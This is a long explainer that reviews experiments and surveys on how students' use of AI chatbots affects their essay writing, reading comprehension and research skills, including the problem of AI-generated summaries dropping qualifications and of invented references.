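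The model also shows how much learning may have depended on the grade. In the same illustration without AI, a student who cares only about her mark, and not about history, would still choose *r* = 2 and *w* = 4 and learn 6 points' worth, because she had no other way to produce the essay. Once AI can write a good enough essay, she does no work and learns nothing. A student who values knowledge twice as much as the one in the table won't delegate until the AI essay is better than 11, and still learns 4 if she does. Contractor and Reyes conclude more generally that before AI, students who cared only about grades learned anyway, and that those students are the most likely to delegate now.

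Raising the stakes of the essay helps only until AI tools improve enough. If the student in the table cared twice as much about the essay's quality, the AI essay would have to reach 13 before she handed it over, but a better AI tool will reach that level. Rewarding knowledge directly, for example with an unaided exam, works for longer because it gives her a reason to read even after she has delegated the essay.

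Contractor and Reyes built the model partly to explain results they already had, so its agreement with their averages is a weak test of it. The model also treats delegation as all or nothing, whereas many students have AI write only a paragraph or revise the draft it gives them. A proper test would vary the rewards at random, for instance by telling a random half of a class that an unaided exam will follow, and then compare how much each half reads and delegates.

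### Revising an essay with ChatGPT

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how AI changes the process of writing. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 117 university students who spoke English as a second language. Each student had two hours to read English texts on AI, scaffolding (temporary support for learners) and adapting lessons to different pupils, and to write an essay of 200 to 400 words on education in 2035. Nobody had outside help at this stage.

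The students then had an hour to revise their essays and were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4, which had been given the readings, the marking scheme and the student's essay, and told to give advice but not write the essay. A second group could chat online with an experienced teacher of academic writing. A third had checklist software that commented on grammar, style, originality and content. The fourth had no extra help. Each group had between 25 and 35 students.

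The students answered ten questions on AI in education before the session and again within a day of it. They also took a ten-question test on AI in healthcare, meant to measure transfer.

| Help with revision | Essay before revising (out of 25) | Gain from revising | Gain on knowledge test (percentage points) | Transfer test (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13.5 | 3.6 | 19.3 | 78.2 |
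| Human expert | 14.9 | 1.5 | 13.7 | 77.1 |
| Checklist | 14.4 | 1.4 | 16.1 | 77.7 |
| None | 14.7 | 1.6 | 20.0 | 78.5 |

The ChatGPT group improved their essays by about two points more than each of the other groups, and these differences were statistically reliable. The groups did not differ reliably in knowledge or transfer, so ChatGPT improved students' performance without raising or lowering how much they learned about the subject compared with revising alone.

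The gain in essay scores is less impressive than it looks. The ChatGPT group started about a point behind the students who had no help and finished less than a point ahead, averaging 17.1 against 16.3. Weaker drafts also have more easy mistakes to fix. Some of the improvement was ChatGPT's own writing, because students copied its example sentences into their essays despite the restriction.

The finding of equal learning is also weak, because the study could easily have missed a real loss. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true difference between the ChatGPT group and the group without help could be as large as eight percentage points in either direction. Adding writing to a school unit usually improves learning by 0.2 to 0.3 SD, which would be only three or four points on this test. The students had also done two hours of reading and writing before they could open ChatGPT,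 so they had already had most of their chances to learn. Even an hour with an expert teacher made no measurable difference. Nobody wrote a second essay without help, so the study can't show whether students became better or worse at writing or revising.

Fan and colleagues recorded students' mouse movements, keystrokes and page views, and sorted them into activities such as reading, planning and evaluating. The groups behaved almost identically in the first two hours. During the hour of revision, students with help from ChatGPT or the human expert wrote more and went back to the readings less than students without help.

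Fan and colleagues also mapped which activities tended to follow one another. Students without help moved back and forth between their essay, the readings and the instructions. Those with ChatGPT cycled through asking ChatGPT, editing and evaluating. Students with the human expert could rely on someone else just as much, but they still connected their revisions to the readings. Fan and colleagues call the ChatGPT pattern potential "metacognitive laziness", meaning that students depend on AI and leave it to regulate the work.

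The recordings support only part of that description. The AI group returned to the instructions and marking scheme more often than students with no help, although The Hechinger Report says they spent less time making sure they understood the assignment. They also planned and monitored their work about as often as students with no help. Only the checklist group did more evaluating than the students without help, partly because opening the checklist while working on the essay counted as evaluation. Asking ChatGPT a question counted as "other", even if a student was checking her work by asking whether her argument met the marking scheme.

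The drop in reading is harder to dismiss. In the 1807 paper, the student would have fixed a weak paragraph by asking ChatGPT about it when she might otherwise have reopened Williams. That is consistent with students losing time on the material, though in this experiment the loss was too small or too late to show up in the test.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge they had no developed measure of metacognitive laziness. AlphaGalileo's *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence* reports that researchers including Dragan Gašević, who also worked on their experiment, have since published a questionnaire to measure it.

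Students might also work less because they enjoy the task less. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) suggests that students who hand over planning and checking may feel less in control and so lose interest. Fan and colleagues found no sign of this. Students with ChatGPT rated their interest and enjoyment at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for those without help, a difference that could be due to chance. But the students worked for only an hour, which may be too short a time for them to lose interest.

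### Do regular AI users think less about their coursework?

Habits take longer to form than a laboratory session lasts. To study them, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed science, technology, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities between April and June 2025, and kept 299 usable responses. The students rated how much they trusted AI, how routinely they used it, and three of their own habits in coursework: reflecting on what they understood, wanting to know why something works, and thinking critically about evidence.

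Students who used AI more reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less desire to understand. The link was strongest for reflection, with a standardised coefficient of −0.66, meaning that students one standard deviation higher in AI use were, on average, about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower in reflection. The coefficients were −0.41 for critical thinking and −0.21 for desire to understand. Students who trusted AI more also used it more (0.64).

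Heavy use of AI was more common among students who liked technology, felt confident with computers and were comfortable with risk. These students also reported weaker habits of thought, which Choudhuri and colleagues had not expected, since science courses tend to reward the same traits. The pattern was similar for beginning and advanced students, and for those with more or less experience of AI, which suggests that students may not grow out of any problem by themselves.

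Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that students who hand over their thinking may get less practice, find it harder to work alone, and so need AI more. The survey is consistent with this cycle, but it can't show that AI use came first. Students who were never much interested in understanding the material have a reason to let AI do the work. A student with a job, five courses and little sleep might both use AI heavily and reflect little, even if neither caused the other.

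The statistical method doesn't solve this problem. Choudhuri and colleagues drew a diagram with arrows from trust to use and from use to weaker habits, then estimated the strength of each link. They based the direction of the arrows on theory. Because they collected answers only once, a diagram with some of the arrows reversed could fit the data about as well. They say that they report associations, not causes, and recommend following students over time.

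The survey also relied on students' opinions of themselves and did not measure what they had learned. A student who has just reported using AI all the time may feel that she can't be very reflective, and rate herself lower. Because the survey combined its questions about AI use into one score, it can't separate the effects of delegation from those of explanatory use.

### Could students do less and learn more?

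All of this assumes that a student who does less of the work learns less, and there is a serious case against that assumption. Much of the effort spent on a paper teaches little, such as an hour spent looking for a speech that the library catalogue has filed under the wrong name. A student may also struggle with an argument essay because she has never seen a good one. If AI shows her a clear example on the question she is working on, she might learn more from ten minutes with it than from an evening of writing badly.

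In the model, if AI tripled what the student learned from each unit of research, she could hand over the essay, do half as much work as she would have done without AI (4 units against 8), and still end up knowing more (10 against 8). She would break even if AI raised her learning per unit to a little over two and a half times the normal amount. Experiments are needed to show whether any AI tool teaches that well, and the answer is likely to differ between students and subjects.

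At Middlebury, the students with AI access spent less of their time writing and still did better on the unaided tests. They spent more of it reading and searching, so they hadn't simply worked less.

Better examples may also help some people more than others. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by David Autor and colleagues in which lawyers drafted patents with an AI assistant. Afterwards, senior lawyers did better work on their own, but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers could see what was good about the AI's drafts because they had written many themselves. That would fit Bjork's point that learners must already know enough to benefit from a difficulty. The result is less encouraging for first-year students, who have written few papers and may not recognize what makes one good.

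## What happens to reading?

People who read an AI summary instead of a text understand the text less well. People who get AI help with reading questions also do worse on the next few questions they answer alone. Asking a chatbot for explanations while reading seems to do little harm compared with just reading, but pupils remember more if they take notes.

The student with the 1807 paper could read a one-page AI summary of a chapter of Williams and never open the book. She could read the chapter and ask a chatbot what "mercantilism" means. Or she could paste in her teacher's question about what Williams takes for granted and copy the reply without working out the answer herself.

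In practice, using AI to help with reading can turn into using it in place of much of the reading. Tech & Learning's *The Right AI Can Help Students With Assigned Readings, Suggests New Research* quotes a researcher, Fu, who was surprised to find students reading mainly the AI summaries and "selectively dipping back into the original text". These students had the text in front of them and would probably have said they were using AI to help them read it.

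### What a summary leaves out

Here is an invented passage of the kind the student might find in a local history:

> In 1792, some 2,100 people in Aldermouth signed a petition against the slave trade. The town's merchants seemed to have changed their minds, but historians can trace only 700 of the names, and most of those belong to weavers and shopkeepers. The petition is therefore probably a sign of popular feeling, at least in a year when few people could afford sugar anyway. One weaver, however, wrote in his diary that his foreman stood beside the petition at the workshop door, and that nobody liked to refuse.

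And here is an invented summary:

> In 1792, the people of Aldermouth petitioned against the slave trade. Most signers were weavers and shopkeepers, which shows that ordinary people, not merchants, opposed it.

The summary is short and clear, and a student who learned it could answer a quiz question about who signed. But it leaves out the word "probably", the remark about sugar and the 1,400 names that nobody can trace. It also gives only the historian's conclusion, so a student doesn't see how the historian starts with a tempting explanation, checks it against the names and gives it up. The diary is the most serious omission because it is evidence against the claim, and it would be the most useful part of the passage for an essay on how far petitions reveal public opinion.

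She could ask the chatbot for evidence on the other side, but the summary gives her no reason to think there is any.

Real AI summaries also lose qualifications. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the scientific texts they came from. The study counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people and not just those in the study, used the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, "The drug helps patients" is broad, while "62% of patients in the trial improved" is not. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. That number rose to 80 when the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

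The models differed a great deal, and summaries by three versions of Claude were not reliably broader than the originals. Human summarisers also simplify, but Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in AI summaries of medical articles than in summaries experts had written for doctors. Their measure is strict, since it counts even a change from "improved" to "improves" as broader. They tested no model released after early 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

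### Reading the summary instead

*Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages* (Etkin, Etkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI tools affected reading comprehension in 195 Americans aged 18 to 22. Each person read five passages from the ACT, a college admission test, one without AI and four with different AI tools, in random order. After each passage, they answered ten multiple-choice questions without being able to look back.

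One tool replaced the passage with a summary. Another organized the full passage under headings. The other two were chatbots shown beside the passage, one that answered questions and one that asked Socratic questions. The table gives the percentage of questions people answered correctly, grouped by their scores on college admission tests taken up to five years earlier. The last column is a weighted average of the three groups.

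| What people read | Lower scorers (71) | Never took the test (53) | Higher scorers (71) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 66.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 68.8 |
| Summary alone | 61.5 | 56.8 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| Passage with headings | 67.3 | 61.9 | 73.0 | 67.9 |
| Passage and a chatbot that answers | 66.9 | 61.7 | 74.4 | 68.2 |
| Passage and a chatbot that asks | 71.7 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 71.4 |

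All three groups did worse with the summary, though the drop was statistically reliable only among the higher scorers. The average loss was about six percentage points, or roughly two-thirds of a question out of ten. That is a modest loss if the summary saves a lot of time, and a student may reasonably use summaries to decide which of twenty articles to read properly. The loss is harder to justify for the two or three texts her argument depends on.

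Etkin and colleagues emphasise a different finding, that AI tools help weaker readers and harm stronger ones. Their main evidence is poor, because they sorted people into weak and strong readers by their score on the one passage without AI, then measured the effect of each tool against that same score. Someone who got a dull passage on a bad day would count as a weak reader, and would probably do better on the next passage with or without AI. They also grouped people by admission test scores, which avoids this problem, but the pattern there is much weaker. The chatbot that asked questions reliably helped the lower scorers and those who had never taken the test, but these are two positive results out of a dozen comparisons, so they need repeating.

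AI study guides are more likely to help when students also read the full text. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, Klopukh (2026) gave 273 undergraduates at the University of Maryland five minutes to read each of six passages, which were about 900 words long. The students then had another five minutes per passage. A randomly chosen third reread the passage, another third had the passage alongside a study guide by ChatGPT, and the rest had it alongside a guide with 20 blanks to fill in from menus.

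The three groups did equally well on the test, and the data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by a factor of about 6 to 11. The test conditions favoured the guides, because Klopukh had corrected them by hand and made sure they contained what students needed for the inference questions. Students who used the guides learned no more than students who reread the passage, although they enjoyed it more.

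Students who filled in the blanks did better than those with the plain guide on questions that matched a blank, and they were less overconfident about how well they would do. These results fit the evidence on retrieval and on finding out what one doesn't know, but the benefit didn't extend to the rest of the passage.

### Chatbot or notebook?

Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025) ran the largest classroom experiment on explanations, reported in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*. They recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 from seven English secondary schools in 2024, and analysed the results of 344. Pupils spent 10 to 15 minutes studying each of two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis.

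Every pupil had a chatbot for one of the passages. It ran on the older GPT-3.5, and the researchers had set it up to define words, explain ideas and summarise. For the other passage, a randomly chosen group took notes without the chatbot, while the rest took notes and had the chatbot. Three days later, the pupils took an unannounced test on both passages without help.

| Compared with the chatbot alone | Facts (out of 20) | Understanding (out of 12) | Free recall (out of 50) |
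|---|---|---|---|
| Notes alone (184 pupils) | 10.8 against 8.8 (0.44 SD) | 4.9 against 4.0 (0.38 SD) | 5.4 against 4.3 (0.21 SD) |
| Chatbot and notes (160 pupils) | 9.7 against 9.0 (0.13 SD) | 4.1 against 3.8 (0.14 SD) | 4.2 against 4.3 (−0.02 SD) |

Pupils did better on all three measures with notes alone than with the chatbot alone. Adding notes to the chatbot helped a little with facts and understanding but not with free recall, in which pupils wrote down whatever they could remember. The advantage over the chatbot alone was larger for notes alone than for notes with the chatbot, but this comparison is less certain because it is between different pupils.

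One reason may be that many pupils in the combined condition took few notes of their own. In about a quarter of cases, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in a pupil's notes also appeared in the chatbot's replies. Pupils who copy an explanation don't have to select information or restate it in their own words.

Pupils spent slightly less time on the passage when they had only the chatbot, 0.8 minutes less than with notes and 1.5 minutes less than with both. Time on the passage did not predict test scores, so the shorter time probably doesn't explain the result.

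Among pupils who had tried the chatbot and notes separately, 42% preferred the chatbot, though it was less effective, and 27% preferred notes. The others had no preference or weren't sure. These pupils also rated the chatbot as more helpful for learning. Among those who had tried the chatbot with and without notes, half preferred having both and only 16% preferred the chatbot alone. One thing they liked about notes was that the work was their own.

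Pupils used the chatbot more to understand their reading than to avoid it. Of 4,929 messages, 2,265 asked for background or further explanation, such as why Nelson Mandela had spent so long in prison. Another 749 asked for condensed versions, such as summaries or key points, and 615 asked what the text meant. About a tenth were off topic, including a request to hear about Harry Potter. Only six questioned whether the chatbot could be trusted.

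The test covered only the passage, so a pupil who asked about Mandela's life may have learned something worthwhile that the scores don't reflect. The experiment also had no group that just read. Its results show that the chatbot was worse than taking notes, a well-established way to learn, but not whether it was worse than reading without any aid. The figures from Etkin and colleagues suggest it may not be, since people with a chatbot that answered questions scored about the same as people with the passage alone.

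Some evidence suggests that readers don't always gain by doing more of the work. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) describes an experiment in which 36 adults made notes in the margins of a document with varying amounts of AI help. The methods that left more to the reader did not lead to better comprehension, and readers generally preferred more AI involvement. An experiment this small could easily have missed a difference as large as the one in the English schools.

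The researchers behind the school experiment work either for Microsoft, which sells AI products, or for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which uses AI in its products. The main result is unfavourable to chatbots, so there is little reason to suspect bias there. Their view that chatbots and notes complement each other deserves more caution, because the combination did worse than notes alone. They suggest that pupils first explore a text with the chatbot and then take notes without it, or that the software block pasting. Both ideas are sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

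The passages were also about a page long and suited to the pupils' level, and a few pupils said they couldn't think of anything to ask. Explanations might help more with a difficult chapter. But Jake Hofman, in *How note-taking and AI reading aids could work together to support learning*, points out that he and his colleagues watched pupils who were in classrooms and had nothing else to do. Pupils hurrying through homework might ask about Mandela less and simply request the answer more often.

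### Getting answers, then losing the chatbot

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when AI help suddenly stops. Their three randomised experiments, one on reading and two on fractions, included 1,222 American adults in total. In each, half or slightly more of the participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. Then the sidebar disappeared, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

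The reading problems came from practice material for the SAT, another college admission test. Each one paired two short texts with opposing views, for instance on whether competitive video gaming is a sport, with a question about how the second author would respond to the first. This is a smaller version of comparing Williams with Drescher. The chatbot had access to the texts, the question and the four possible answers, so nobody using it had to read the texts.

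| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI | Solved alone: controls | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the reading experiment, people who had lost the chatbot solved 76% of the final problems, compared with 89% for people who never had it. They also skipped more problems, where a skip is any answer given in under five seconds. If skipped problems counted as wrong, as they did with fractions, about half of the gap comes from people who didn't really try and half from people who tried but answered wrong.

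The first fraction experiment has a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions. But people with the chatbot could pass this test even if they couldn't do fractions themselves. The control group lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group only 6 of 191, so more of the weakest people stayed in the AI group and pulled its average down.

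Liu and colleagues recognised this and ran the second experiment to fix it. This time everyone started with three easy problems without help, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude, and the two groups lost similar shares of people. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically reliable. The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points and was no longer reliable, so the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the paper's title implies. That evidence comes mostly from the reading experiment, the smallest of the three. There too, exclusions removed a slightly larger share of the AI group, but the result held when the researchers also dropped that group's two lowest scorers.

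After the second fraction experiment, participants reported how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the controls, so the loss was concentrated among people who had mainly asked for answers.

However, the participants with the chatbot chose how to use it. Those who left it alone solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group, which had no chatbot. Ignoring the chatbot can't have made them better at fractions than the control group, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. Similarly, some of those who asked for answers may have been less determined. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but those problems measured ability only roughly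 and determination poorly.

Ten minutes is too short a time to lose the ability to read, so something else must explain these results. One possibility is practice, since the controls had just worked through five similar reading problems, while many people in the AI group may have read none of them closely. Liu and colleagues propose two other explanations: ordinary work may start to feel slow and tiring after a few instant answers, and people who have not struggled with a problem and solved it may not know that they can. The experiments don't separate these three explanations. But if either of the last two is right, a student who used AI for last week's reading may give up sooner on this week's, in addition to having learned less from last week's.

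### Reading ability over years

Most of these experiments test how well people remember or understand a text they have just studied, which is different from being able to read a new one. Only Liu and colleagues tested people on new texts, and they did so within minutes. They say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether it would grow or fade with daily use.

No experiment found so far follows reading ability over years of AI use. The longest delay in the reading experiments above was three days, and the longest text was about 900 words. University students have to follow an argument through whole chapters, and they build the vocabulary, background knowledge and patience to do this over many years of reading. For a pupil who mostly reads summaries, the missed hours of reading could matter far more than six percentage points on one quiz.

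Some specialists already want to limit how AI is used, without waiting for the evidence. In Reading Rockets' *AI and Reading Comprehension Instruction*, the literacy expert Timothy Shanahan argues that AI should assist the teacher, not the reader, because he expects some uses to undermine children's progress.

AI could also help some pupils become better readers. Many pupils in the English schools said the chatbot made difficult material more accessible, and the Middlebury students with AI spent more of their time reading and searching. A pupil who would have abandoned Williams on the second page might finish the chapter if she can ask what a sentence means, and she might read more books over several years. To test this, researchers could let a random half of classes use AI for their set reading for a year or more, then test every class without AI or other help on texts new to them.

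## What happens to research skills?

The student writing about 1807 has to find Williams and Drescher before she can read them. People who look something up with a chatbot instead of a search engine check fewer sources, and in several experiments they had less to say about the subject afterwards. But those experiments tested what people had learned about topics such as gardening, diet or sunscreen, not whether they became worse at searching. The worry that AI weakens that skill rests mainly on the fact that people get less practice at searching when they use it.

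### What a search involves

In a library catalogue, she might start with "abolition of slavery" and get thousands of results, many of them about the United States. She adds "Britain" and "1807". One title contains the phrase "economic decline", which she hadn't thought of, so she searches for that next. She opens five results and closes one, a revision website with no named author. Two of the others cite Williams, so she looks for his book, and a review of it leads her to Drescher. When she sees that the two historians disagree about trade figures, she checks where each got his numbers.

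Marois (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*, notes that learning from a web search takes some knowledge of the subject and the ability to regulate one's own work. A student using a chatbot needs less of both. She types in her essay question and gets five clear paragraphs that name two historians. She hasn't chosen search terms, picked among results, opened a page or compared the two authors, and she may not realise that there were choices to make.

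Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting*, studied which steps drop out. They randomly assigned 80 people to use either ChatGPT or Google to learn about nutrition and meal planning for at least ten minutes a day over eight days. Participants described their searches in a diary. The Google users added a code to each search to remove Google's AI summary.

| What the diary entry mentions | ChatGPT | Google |
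|---|---|---|
| Starting with a broad question | 67% | 96% |
| Browsing with no particular aim | 9% | 44% |
| Following up on something already found | 37% | 28% |
| Choosing information because its source is credible | 0% | 31% |
| Checking against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Taking away facts or principles | 66% | 97% |
| Taking away a finished product, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |

ChatGPT users followed up on what they found at least as often as Google users, so they weren't just accepting the first answer. But they had only one source, and none of them wrote in their entries about choosing information for its credibility. They were also more likely to get something ready-made. When one participant asked how much protein, fat and carbohydrate a balanced meal should contain, ChatGPT supplied a meal plan and then a grocery list. A Google user with a similar question found the recommended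 proportions on a dietitian's blog.

Google users didn't check much either, since four in five of their entries mention no second source. Diaries also record only what people think to write down. More than half of the participants dropped out or submitted entries too poor to use, leaving 14 people with ChatGPT and 21 with Google. On the final test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 points and the Google group 12.9. The gap is about half a standard deviation but could be due to chance in such a small sample.

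The groups differed most clearly on a question about reading a nutrition label, which 57% of the ChatGPT group and 95% of the Google group answered correctly. They had done about equally well on it before the study. Two ChatGPT users wrote that they missed seeing real examples. A history student who reads a chatbot's description of a petition but never looks at one might have similar trouble.

Searching also turns up things by accident, as the review did for the student with the 1807 paper. Students interviewed for *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for Learning* (2024) said this happened more often with Google, where they could click on anything that looked interesting. But *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) reports findings consistent with AI users exploring more widely, so chatbots may not narrow everyone's search.

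### Writing advice for a friend

*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, by the marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (*PNAS Nexus*, October 2025), is by far the largest test of what people learn from searching. It reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. In most of them, people researched an everyday topic with an AI tool or a normal web search and then wrote advice on it for a friend. Writing advice, like writing an essay, requires people to decide what matters and put it in their own words.

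*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,104 people researched how to plant a vegetable garden. Across the early experiments, people who learned from AI summaries spent less time on their research, said they had learned less and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was also shorter and more like other people's.

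Melumad and Yun tested whether people learned less from ChatGPT only because it gave them fewer facts. They let 1,979 people type a single query and then showed everyone the same information, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but some people saw its AI Overview and others saw the ordinary links. Melumad writes in ScienceAlert that people who got the summary still learned less deeply in both experiments.

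According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had researched it. They found the advice based on AI less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it.

One remedy would be to put links to the original sources beside the summary. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* (Science News Explores) reports that when Melumad and Yun tried this with about 800 people, only about one in four clicked on any link. The advice from people given the links was still shallower than that of people who had used ordinary search. The share who click may be similar in daily life. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that in a British Ipsos survey,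 one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links.

The results are consistent, but they don't transfer easily to a history paper. People were giving advice about vegetables, where almost any sensible advice is good, and nobody had to decide between two experts who disagreed. Melumad and Yun also judged depth partly by people's own reports of how much they had learned. People were paid the same whatever they wrote, so they may have kept their advice short because they were bored rather than because they knew little. The AI groups also spent less time on their research, which may explain some of the difference, rather than the missing steps.

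In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) avoided some of these problems in an earlier and much smaller experiment. In spring 2023 they gave 91 students at a German university exactly 20 minutes to find out whether mineral nanoparticles in sunscreen are a health risk, a question that scientists had not settled. Half used Google and half used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Afterwards, without notes, the students wrote a recommendation to a fictitious friend and gave reasons for it.

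The ChatGPT users found the work easier. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the effort of sorting out what was relevant at 3.0 and the complexity of the material at 3.2, while Google users rated them at 4.0 and 4.4. But the ChatGPT users gave fewer good reasons. They mentioned an average of 1.2 out of seven relevant points, such as the danger of inhaling particles from a spray, while Google users mentioned 1.9, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

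Stadler and colleagues call this a difference in the quality of reasoning, but they measured it by counting points, so a student who explained one point thoroughly would score lower than one who listed three. The ChatGPT users may also have finished early and waited for the 20 minutes to pass. Their recommendations were about as varied as those of the Google users, which is some evidence against the fear that a chatbot leads everyone to the same opinion.

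Stadler and colleagues suggest that the ChatGPT users gave fewer reasons because they put less mental effort into connecting ideas. In an exploratory analysis, students' ratings of that effort (3.1 with ChatGPT, 4.8 with Google) accounted for a little under half of the difference. But one of the statements students rated was that it was difficult to connect the central content, and a student could agree with that because she was thinking hard or because she was lost.

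Students who use AI do not always do worse than those who use other sources. *Communication-Based Teaching on Childhood Obesity and the Planetary Health Diet*, a trial with medical students, reports that students using ChatGPT and those using Google both gave more detailed answers to a counselling task than those given printed material or a video. The trial measured performance on the task, whereas Stadler and colleagues took away the students' notes.

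### Using a chatbot and a search engine together

Students can use a chatbot and a search engine together. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, randomly assigned 96 vocational college students to use ChatGPT (running GPT-5.3), the search engine Bing, or both. The students had 20 minutes to solve a problem about the rules for online purchases, using conflicting or incomplete information, and 10 minutes for a similar problem. A camera tracked where they looked on the screen.

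| | ChatGPT only | Bing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 12% | 23% | 28% |
| Tried to check a claim with a second source | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Revised their answer | 31% | 59% | 78% |
| Trust (out of 5) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Minutes spent on the two problems | 24.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
| Score on first problem | 78.3 | 80.7 | 84.4 |
| Score on second problem | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

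Students with both tools checked the most and scored highest on the second problem, and they finished sooner than those with only Bing. Students with only ChatGPT were the most trusting and checked the least.

The comparison disadvantaged the ChatGPT group because Ma and colleagues did not let them open web pages. They could "check" a claim only by asking ChatGPT for another source. The markers also scored the quality of students' sources as one of four criteria, so students without web access were likely to lose points there. Even so, their scores on the second problem were not reliably lower than those of students who used only Bing.

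Ma and colleagues call the second problem a test of transfer, but all the students kept their tools for it. It therefore measured performance with those tools, and can't show whether students who had used both would check sources better without ChatGPT. Individual students who compared sources tended to score higher, whereas clicking on more sources was not separately associated with scores. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that teachers should ask students what two sources disagree about instead of requiring a minimum number of links.

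The students in this experiment also had instructions to verify what they found. Melumad and Yun's participants had links but apparently less reason to open them, and three-quarters did not. A student with both tools can search well, but she may not see the need, or may not bother unless her teacher asks her to. In *Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning CSP* (2026), which covers a computer science course, pupils complained that what they found on Google was too difficult to understand, and only one commented on a false statement by ChatGPT.

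### References to works that don't exist

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. References are easy to imitate because they follow a fixed pattern of surname, title, journal and year. A model that has no search tool, or doesn't use the one it has, can still produce a reference that suits the topic.

Suppose the student asks a chatbot for evidence about the petitions and it gives her "S. Drescher, 'Sugar Prices and Petition Signatures, 1788–1792', *Journal of British Studies*, 1985". In this made-up example, the historian and the journal are real, and the title sounds like something he might have written, but the article does not exist. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), fabricated references are correctly formatted, suit their context and are almost impossible to recognise as fake without looking them up. Several expert reviewers of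 conference papers have failed to notice them.

Invented references have become common in absolute numbers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references from 2025 were to works that don't exist. The invented references disproportionately credited men and scholars who were already prominent, so students can't rely on a well-known author's name as a sign that a reference is real.

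Invented references are still rare as a share of all references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) examined 50 recent survey articles about language models and found that about 0.14% of their references were invented, most of them in a few articles. The first version of the study put the figure at 17%, but nearly all of that came from the study's own errors in extracting and classifying references.

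Both figures describe finished papers by researchers, many of whom presumably checked their references or found them without AI. So they don't show how often a chatbot invents a reference when a student asks for one. That rate is harder to state for current tools, because many earlier studies tested only a few models, under conditions too different to compare.

To catch an invented reference, the student has to know that chatbots produce them, and then look for the work somewhere other than the chatbot. Invented references often combine real details, so she has to check that the author, title, journal and year all belong to the same work, not just that Drescher's name appears in a library catalogue. If she can't find the work, she should leave the reference out or ask a librarian. It may still be real, since catalogues have gaps and a real reference may contain a misspelling. Researchers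 can also mistake a real reference for an invented one, as the corrected 17% shows.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

AI tools should invent fewer references when they search the web and link to what they find, because the addresses come from search results. But a tool that can search doesn't always do so. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, by Strauss, Yang and colleagues, examined about 14,000 conversations with AI systems that could search. Google's Gemini answered without fetching any web page in 34% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 24%, and 92% of Gemini's answers had no clickable source. These are older models, and the figures may have changed.

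Even when a link works, the page may not support the claim it is cited for. According to a headline listed beside PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, a study found that cited sources did not support over 10% of the factual claims in Google's AI search summaries. At that rate, if a student took 30 claims from such summaries, about three would not be supported by their cited sources.

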